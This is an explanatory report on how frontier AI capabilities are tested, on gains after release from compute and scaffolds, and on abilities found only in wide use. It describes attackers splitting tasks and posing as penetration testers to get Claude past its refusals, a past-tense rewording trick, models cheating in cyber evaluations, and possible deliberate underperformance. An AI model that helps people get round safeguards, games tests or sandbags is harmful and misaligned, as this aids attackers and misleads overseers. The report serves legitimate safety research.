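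Companies that used the model were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged it as good as an elite security researcher, although it did not find any new types of flaw. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, noticed that it raised few false alarms, and the maintainers of curl agreed. Carlini and colleagues had human experts check 198 of its reports, and in 89% of them the experts gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model. Accurate reports matter because people have to check each one before anyone can repair the software.

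Outsiders could verify little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unrepaired, so describing them would have helped attackers. The company instead published digital fingerprints of some of its reports, so readers could later confirm that it had not changed them. Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in writing exploits was real and large, but that the improvement in finding flaws probably came more from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

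### The UK institute's test networks

AISI has measured the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and has repeatedly had to replace its tests. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved to puzzles in which a model breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of data. Its most demanding tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate attack that GPT-5.5 later completed too. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which never finished the attack. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. AISI warned that test networks without active defences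 would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

Within weeks, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, points out that a later version of the same model can noticeably change an estimate of what AI can do. A government that tested only the first version it received would have underestimated the newer one.

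The institute also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but AISI could not determine by how much. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process on each task. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a task length.

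AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route that designers had planted for the attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

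On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, after a technical fault cut short the twelfth. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute wrote, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

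Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One important Windows defence did not work in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to gain themselves. The National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

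These weaknesses explain part of the success, but not why GPT-5.6 Sol failed while its successors never failed. AISI regards the scores as a minimum, since better scaffolds or larger budgets could raise them. It also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the institute admitted progress had been faster than it forecast, even though it had kept raising its forecasts throughout the year.

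Academic tests became too easy just as quickly. In May, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of ExploitBench's 41 cases, while no other model did so in any case without special software. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. Some harder tests remain. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" tasks in one of the company's test suites, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

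High scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached an answer before counting it as a success.

### Whether testing would work again

The Mythos Preview case supports monitoring in one important respect. A forecaster who followed Epoch AI's trend would have expected this level of skill about seven months later, but Anthropic found the jump anyway by testing the model directly. It did so within six weeks of first using the model and limited access before most attackers could try it. AISI then independently confirmed much of the result.

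Conditions were favourable, though, because Anthropic and AISI had been testing models for hacking skills for years. The surprise was how good the model was at something they already tested for, so the case is much weaker evidence that testing would catch an ability nobody had thought of.

Computer security is also unusually easy to keep testing once models outgrow the existing tests. Researchers can ask a model to attack real software on an isolated machine, then use other programs to confirm whether a flaw exists. Anthropic had no method as clear for automated AI research. Mythos Preview outperformed top human performers on all the research tasks that Anthropic had used to show that earlier models were safely limited. The company therefore relied mainly on its experience using the model. It also surveyed 18 employees, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher.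 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Late in its testing, Anthropic discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

The restriction also depended on Anthropic's judgement, since its safety policy would have allowed it to release Mythos Preview to everyone. OpenAI did release GPT-5.5, which seemed about equally skilled on AISI's puzzles, although with safeguards against misuse. When GPT-6 Astra's abilities became apparent in the summer, OpenAI responded under a framework it had already written, which makes protection depend less on executives' decisions at the time. That framework still allowed OpenAI to sell Astra to the public in September with added protections, more than two months before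 AISI published the Zero Energy results.

Anthropic had a team of security researchers who kept examining the model after the standard tests stopped being informative. A developer without such a team would have seen a perfect score on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that Anthropic already considered too easy, and a rise from 67% to 83% on CyberGym. That developer could easily have mistaken the model for an ordinary improvement and released it.

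## How much can a model gain after release without retraining?

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do with the tools and budget the testers give it. Companies base most of their safety decisions on tests run before release. If people can later make the same model much more capable without changing its weights, a test result that was correct can become misleading.

Goemans and colleagues divide these non-model gains into inference gains (more computing power for each answer), systems gains (scaffolds, tools or extra training for a narrow purpose) and asset gains (restricted data, equipment or expertise). They exclude the developer's standard post-training. In practice, people combine these gains. For example, an agent that searches for software flaws needs tools for inspecting code and enough computing power to try many ideas.

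### A common unit for different gains

A web browser may help a model answer factual questions, while a better prompt may help it with arithmetic. Five extra points on one test are hard to compare with five on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It measures how many times more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well, once enhanced, as an ordinary model trained with C′, then

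compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and teaching it to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much computing power. With the tools, it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. On those tests, the gain was equivalent to using more than 20 times as much computing power in training. On another set of questions it was equivalent to about 7 times as much, and in translation there was almost no gain, even though one of the tools was a translation system.

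Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results. Most of the enhancements they studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, 0.01% would be $5,000. Some methods needed no extra training but made each answer about 100 times more expensive.

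These figures are rough and describe models from 2023 and earlier. Inventors of a new method tend to choose tests that show it at its best. The unit also stops being useful where more training barely helps. On one set of mathematics problems, a simple curve gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of the estimates from that curve implausibly high. They also suspected that several enhancements together improve a model by less than the product of their separate gains.

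### More computing power for each answer

With a larger token budget, a model can reason for longer, check its work, recover from mistakes or make several separate attempts. Until recently this often achieved little because models lost track of long tasks, but reinforcement learning has made them better at using the extra computing power. Anyone who can pay for more tokens can get this gain, without special skill or access to the weights.

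Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use, to keep costs down. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. About 8% of the institute's hacking tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

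success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(T)

Here T is the number of tokens, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. Another doubling, to 100 million, should raise success to about 35%.

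This regularity makes inference gains the easiest kind to forecast. However, the line must flatten before it reaches 100%. Also, b is larger for newer models, so a forecaster cannot reuse last year's value.

The token limit also affects which tasks a model appears able to do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours, and with 50 million tokens, tasks that take about 14 hours. No model finished "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step corporate attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

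Testing with a small budget can also understate the rate of progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI's earlier estimate that task length was doubling every 4.7 months came from tests with the smaller budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) looked for the same effect outside computer security by giving six models much larger compute budgets than testers normally allow.

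| Test | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
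| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because testers already allowed large budgets. HealthBench scores barely rose with a budget more than 600 times as large. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues think extra computing power helps most when a model can search, check and revise. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised their scores by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points without that feedback. Hackers often get such feedback immediately, because an exploit either works or fails. Someone trying to make a pathogen would have to wait for laboratory results, so extra computing power would probably help less.

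Models also differ in how much they gain from a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that on the Cybench hacking puzzles, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points when it could spend more than $0.80 per puzzle. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6, because most of the puzzles it solved cost less than that.

### Better tools and scaffolds

A language model alone can only produce text, but with a scaffold it can run a program, use the result and try again. People can also fine-tune a model for one kind of task. Most products built this way, such as customer-service agents, do not extend what the best AI can do. A few do, and building them takes some expertise.

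In March 2024, METR published an experiment on how much such work adds. Its researchers assembled 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and questions that required web searches. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% in the same scaffold. That improvement was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

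METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It added tools, rewrote the prompts and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. Success rose 8 points to 38%, but the increase was too small to rule out chance. Only those 8 points would count as a gain without retraining, because the rest came from OpenAI's post-training.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a well-trained model dramatically more capable. But it had not focused on dangerous abilities, and it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service. The experiment is also partly out of date, because its agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, while some models in AISI's 2026 tests were still improving at 50 million.

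More recent measurements vary widely. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on a test of general research tasks. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. Claude's gap falls to 14 points if runs that ended in software errors count as failures. The results did not support Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. One of the scaffolds had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap between scaffolds.

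By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear benefit from two heavily developed commercial programming scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR compared them with its own general-purpose scaffolds by repeatedly resampling the results. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did better in 14.5% with GPT-5.

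These findings are compatible if a poor scaffold greatly reduces a model's performance but an excellent one adds little to a decent one. In that case, competent testers would miss little of a model's capability until someone invented a better design. Goemans and colleagues consider systems gains harder to forecast than inference gains.

A scaffold can also make a model cheaper to use. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models and found that, in some cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same score as a general one for about a hundredth of the cost. With those savings, a user could double the token budget nearly seven times. But on some tests the same scaffold helped one model and hindered another, so developers would have to test each combination of model and scaffold.

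### Google's Big Sleep and a spying campaign

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, introduced Big Sleep in November 2024. It combines a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. Google later used Big Sleep to find a flaw in the database software SQLite that attackers knew about and were about to use, and blocked the attack.

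In early 2026, Google built a scaffold around its Gemini model to examine its Chrome browser's code. SecurityWeek reports that two Chrome releases then fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 releases combined, and that Google credits the scaffold. Google's models also improved between 2024 and 2026, so the scaffold alone cannot explain the increase.

Big Sleep came from a company that also develops models, but outsiders built the system described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group, which it believes the Chinese government sponsored, was using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded.

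The group's scaffold split each operation into small jobs, gave them to copies of Claude and combined the results. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools and wrote their own code mainly to connect those tools to Claude.

The attackers' scaffold also helped them get around Claude's refusals. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers pretended to be testing their clients' defences. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its output. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations, which it could do because the attackers were using Claude through Anthropic's own service.

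It is less clear whether scaffolds generally make models less safe. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for problems such as bias and flattery. Two of the three scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 percentage points. The third, which split questions into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points. However, that scaffold often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the drop may be due more to the altered questions than to less safe behavior.

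### Restricted data and expertise

A government might give a model secret information about software flaws, data on dangerous pathogens or advice from nuclear weapons experts. It might also connect the model to specialised equipment. The model could then use knowledge missing from its training data, or do things that the developer's testers had no way to try.

Few organisations hold such assets, so this kind of gain spreads less easily than a scaffold. It is also the hardest to estimate, because developers cannot test a model with secrets they are not allowed to see. Goemans and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably measure the current gain, let alone forecast it. Developers can ask national security agencies to run tests with their own data, but the results may not show how much a model would gain from another country's secrets.

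Public data offers a rough comparison. Google researchers trained a language model further on carefully prepared scientific papers, and an 8-billion-parameter version then beat the ordinary 540-billion-parameter version on hard mathematics problems. In their survey, Davidson and colleagues put the gain at a factor of more than 67, although the extra training took about 10% as much computing power as the original. Goemans and colleagues cite that survey for gains of about 1,000 times from specialised data, but Davidson and colleagues had doubts about their highest estimates.

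Continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its weights as people use it, could one day make test results go out of date even faster. Most current models do not learn this way, partly because learning a new task tends to damage older skills. If researchers solve that problem, a model could acquire a dangerous ability or lose some of its safety training after testers had approved it.

### Whether the base model still sets the limit

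Critics can object that tools and computing power achieve little without a strong base model. Big Sleep and many other impressive systems relied on some of the best models of their time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on "The Last Ones" well before it used its 100 million tokens, apparently because the attack was too difficult for it. Davidson and colleagues also found that enhancements often work only once a model is large enough. If the base model matters most, governments can concentrate on the few companies able to train the best models.

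Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model matters and want to keep the rules that focus on it. They reply that even if the newest models always have the greatest abilities, improvements outside the model let people do more with older and smaller ones, so more people can cause any given level of harm.

Old test results are not safe to rely on, even though the base model matters. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so testers who keep the same token limit each year may underestimate each new model by more than the last. Some techniques, however, become less useful as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained less from splitting a budget across ten separate attempts, because they made better use of one long attempt.

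### How to keep test results up to date

One remedy is a safety margin below the dangerous level, which Karnofsky calls a buffer. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for instance, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. Many of the gains that Davidson and colleagues surveyed exceeded the sixfold increase in scale that the policy allowed for, though often only for one kind of task.

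How long a margin lasts depends on how quickly people find improvements. If new enhancements were together equivalent to doubling training compute every year, a sixfold margin would last about 2.6 years. If they were equivalent to doubling it every six months, the margin would last about 1.3 years. Nobody knows the real rate for dangerous abilities. A wider margin lasts longer but restricts more harmless models.

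Regular retesting allows a smaller margin, because it has to cover only the gains people make before the next test. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers also watch research papers, software-sharing sites and agent leaderboards for promising new techniques, and retest whenever one appears. If the results are worrying, a company that runs the model itself can strengthen its filters, remove features, limit use or withdraw the model.

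Automated tests can be cheap to repeat. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking puzzles in the study by McFadyen and colleagues would cost about $3,550 per model. Developing better scaffolds costs more because it takes skilled people's time. Retesting may miss an ability that the model has had since release.

Testers can also stop looking for the most a model could ever do, and ask what a particular attacker could get from it with a given amount of money, skill and time. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success:

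cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

If each attempt costs $10 and one in twenty works, a success costs $200 on average. A lone criminal could afford that, but perhaps only a government or a wealthy gang could afford a success that costs $100,000. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance typically falls about tenfold each year. At that rate, the $100,000 success would cost $1,000 two years later, so an estimate of who can afford it soon goes out of date.

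### Open-weight models

These remedies are much weaker for open-weight models. After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still retest the model and warn defenders of a bad result, but can no longer withdraw it, ban dangerous users or limit how many tokens they use.

An open-weight model would also need a much larger safety margin. The margin for a model on a company's own servers must last until the next test, while the margin for an open-weight model must cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people keep copies. A margin that lasts 2.6 years is not enough for a permanent release. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a private model.

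People with a model's weights can also change it more deeply than a company's customers can. In 2024, METR thought it might have gotten substantially stronger results with full access to GPT-4's weights.

Extra computing power can also narrow the gap between open-weight and private models. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. When an open-weight model can do the same dangerous task as a private one, attackers can avoid the private model's safeguards by using the open-weight model instead.

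Cloud companies could look for suspicious patterns among customers who run open-weight models on rented computers. Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether this would be legal or practical, and it would miss people who own their hardware. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they recommend defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. The US government's AI Action Plan, for example, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and similar materials from suppliers that screen orders.

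## Why some abilities are found only when many people use a model

Retesting a model with better tools may still miss an ability it had all along if nobody thought to test for it. Developers may run thousands of tests on a model that people then use billions of times, so it matters a lot how much developers can infer from a clean result about the uses they did not test.

### What a clean result leaves open

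Clean tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because some other request, tool or budget might have worked. They can, however, put a limit on how often something happens. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in a share p of all uses. The chance of seeing no case of it in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.3% and n is 1,000, the chance that every trial is clean is about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so after 1,000 clean trials testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.3%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general limit as −log(α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error. For 95% confidence this is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. By this rule, the hundred clean tests for lying that the Centre for Future Generations imagines could not rule out a rate of up to 3%.

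At a rate of 0.3%, 10 million uses would produce 30,000 occurrences. The true number could also be zero, and the test result is consistent with both. Testers would need about 30 million trials without an occurrence to bring the limit down to one in 10 million uses. Medicine has the same problem with side effects that did not appear in a clinical trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against treating zero cases as zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

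The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to a thousand, because a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest for the same reason. If a behaviour appears only in long conversations, testing a thousand short ones will not reveal it.

Tasks with several steps add another complication, because failed tests can be much less reassuring if a model keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a published test of two early Gemini models. The testers divided a task into four stages and started each model ten times at the beginning of each stage. Each model failed all forty attempts. From these results, the paper calculates that a model could make 185 attempts at single stages before its chance of finishing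 the whole task might exceed 1% if every failure sent it back to the start, but only 10 if it kept its progress.

Even these figures assume that no hidden factor affects several steps at once. If one user in ten phrases requests in a way that makes every step succeed, and everyone else fails at every step, then each step succeeds 10% of the time. A two-step task would also succeed 10% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if the steps were independent.

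### Failures nobody has seen yet

The rule of three applies to a behaviour that testers have named in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that the next use will produce a kind of failure testers have never seen.

The explanation starts with a statistical problem about animals. A naturalist who has recorded many animals wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. The classic answer, the Good-Turing estimate, is the number of species recorded exactly once divided by the total number of animals recorded. If 50 of 1,000 recorded animals are the only ones of their species in the record, the chance of a new species next is about 5%.

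Developers tend to check results as they go and stop when the results seem good enough, which makes an ordinary estimate unreliable. Li and colleagues designed an upper limit that holds no matter when the developer stops. Their method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a chosen level. Each bet loses money if a new kind appears and makes money if none does. Testing ends once the winnings are too large to be explained by luck.

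The researchers tried this on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions before it could put the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session below 10%. Adding a cheap automated judge reduced the number of sessions that needed a careful check to 896 but raised the total to 8,943.

A 10% chance is high for a product with millions of users, and the method gives a trivial failure the same weight as a catastrophic one. The test tasks must also match real use, or differ from it in a known way. Someone must be able to recognise a failure, so the method would miss an ability whose danger nobody has understood.

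### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it may refuse a request almost every time and still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small chances to learn more from tests that produced no harmful answers. One refused request might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful answer and another a one-in-a-billion chance, but a record of refusals would not show the difference.

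The researchers estimated this chance, p, for each request. They either sampled many answers or read off the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful answer. They then turned each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of requests that score at least ψ, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Extending the line gives the riskiest request a developer should expect in a much larger set.

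For example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest one among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. Some misses were very large, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler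 method. The simpler method underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, and the new method did so in 34%.

Many small risks can also add up. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single request was likely to produce a harmful answer.

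The researchers tested forecasts across at most about three orders of magnitude in the number of requests, while widely used models receive billions of requests a day. The requests in the larger sets also came from the same source as those in the smaller ones, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. Because the researchers had to specify the harmful behaviour beforehand, their method can improve warnings about a known danger but can't reveal one that nobody has thought of.

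### When testers can stand in for users

Testers can also learn from failure in a way that depends more on their skill than on the number of trials. If an expert locksmith spends a month on a lock and can't open it, a casual thief probably can't either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* applies this reasoning to AI. A test gives an upper bound on what malicious users could get from a model if the testers are at least as capable as the users they stand in for.

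The essay describes a hypothetical red team of 100 full-time contractors. They would probably outnumber terrorists working alone, and each would probably be more skilled. If they can't get dangerous help from a model, a lone terrorist probably can't either.

The comparison holds only while the model and the tools around it stay the same, so the red team has to test again as those tools improve. The comparison gives little reassurance about an open-weight model, because no red team is as capable as the whole research community.

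The test task must also resemble the dangerous task or be an easier part of it. Testers have to find the model's best way of working, which may differ from a person's. In one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Testers who make a model follow a human expert's routine could miss what it does best. A test that finds no dangerous ability could also be misleading if the model deliberately underperformed.

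Redwood Research compares testers with malicious users, but harmless users can make discoveries too. A hundred contractors working for a month put in about 16,000 hours, while a million users who spend one hour each put in a million. They spend most of that time on ordinary tasks, but they also bring unusual documents, rare languages and the knowledge of many professions. If a hobbyist finds a new way to use a model and publishes it, a criminal can copy it. The red team can read about it as well, but its earlier result is no longer an upper limit on what malicious users can do with the model.

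### Surprises found after release

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat certain strings of text. The researchers discovered this by accident while studying how language models represent words. ChatGPT replied "distribute" when they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp". A version of GPT-3 answered other strings with evasions or insults.

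This was more a malfunction than an ability. OpenAI had apparently built the models' list of tokens from web text that included user names and computer logs, then trained the models on text that left out much of this material. If so, the models had tokens for words that hardly ever appeared in their training text. Rumbelow and Watkins offered this only as a partial explanation.

LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* dates the report of glitch tokens to 5 February 2023. GPT-2 had been available since 2019 and GPT-3 since 2020, so the tokens went unreported for more than three years in GPT-2 and more than two in GPT-3. Nine days after the report, ChatGPT no longer seemed to be affected by them.

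Anyone with access could have found the fault sooner. Rumbelow and Watkins later asked GPT-3 to repeat each of its 50,257 tokens, a manageable test for someone who thinks of it. But there are about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so testing every possible prompt soon becomes impossible as prompts get longer.

OpenAI's o3 surprised people much sooner after its release in April 2025. Within days, users had discovered that it could work out where a photo was taken, according to Gülen's *o3 model goes viral for spotting real-world locations* (2025). It could crop and enlarge parts of an image to look for clues, and it worked on both indoor and outdoor scenes. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) called the ability "slightly unnerving". A stalker could use it to find someone who had posted a picture online.

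The ability may have existed for months before most people noticed it. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten claimed to have worked with a team that saw the same skill in GPT-4o in 2024, though one reader's comment is weak evidence. The public's surprise also does not show that OpenAI was unaware of the ability.

After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, people began using it to decipher historical messages. Hackaday's *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally* (2026) reported on 20 September that Astra had apparently solved a German message from November 1918. The text describes a British warship's movements, which match its known position at the time.

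Ten days later, the engineer Carter Church announced that Astra had deciphered an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church gave the model one prompt and a poor scan of the letter, which contains about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. Astra searched the web and found a partial key that nobody had connected with the letter, apparently because a historian had catalogued it under the wrong general's name. The key explained 33 of the signs, and the model worked out the others. The task took six hours.

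Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to solve most of them since mid-September. People therefore discovered Astra's ability within a few weeks of its release. Some solvers used Anthropic's models, so the ability may have existed before Astra.

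These discoveries came quickly partly because the answers were easy to check. A wrong key is extremely unlikely to produce a coherent letter that also fits the historical record. People could take much longer to notice an ability whose results are hard to verify, such as giving sound advice on a difficult laboratory procedure.

### Whether harmless surprises warn of dangerous ones

A model's ability to read Napoleon's letters, or its failure to handle a strange word, is unlikely to harm anyone. A defender of monitoring could argue that developers miss such things because they have little reason to look for them. Developers search much harder for abilities that would help with weapons or cyberattacks, so they should miss fewer of those.

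This is a good reason not to estimate the number of dangerous surprises from the number of harmless ones. Many dangerous projects also require materials, equipment and a long series of correct steps, so an ordinary user is unlikely to discover the ability to complete one by accident.

Training does not distinguish between harmless and dangerous abilities, and testers can overlook either kind. Harmless surprises are therefore better evidence about dangers missing from a developer's list than about dangers already on it. They show that a model's useful skill may not become widely known until after release, even when the skill is easy to demonstrate.

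The boundary between the two kinds is not always clear. The same skill that helps a journalist check where someone took a photo can help a stalker. The persistence that solved old ciphers could also help someone look for weaknesses in a computer network. An attacker might use even strange words to make a model behave in ways its safety training did not cover.

Public reports also give a biased picture of what users discover, because someone who finds that a model can help with a serious crime has good reason to keep quiet, while someone who uses it to decipher an old letter will want to tell people. A lack of reports about dangerous abilities is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that those abilities don't exist, especially for open-weight models, because no company can look through the records of what people asked them.

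### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its usefulness or danger in the real world. The first of the three main causes they give is tests that do not measure what they are supposed to, such as multiple-choice questions that a model can answer through shortcuts.

Another cause is that benchmark scores are a poor guide to behaviour in real use. In one study, models trained to sound warmer or more empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as agreeing with false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong scores on medical tests still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

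Finally, testers can't anticipate every way people will use a model. A model may learn from safety training to refuse a harmful request but still answer if the user puts it in the past tense. Testers can easily check for this trick once someone has discovered it, but until then they would have to think of it themselves.

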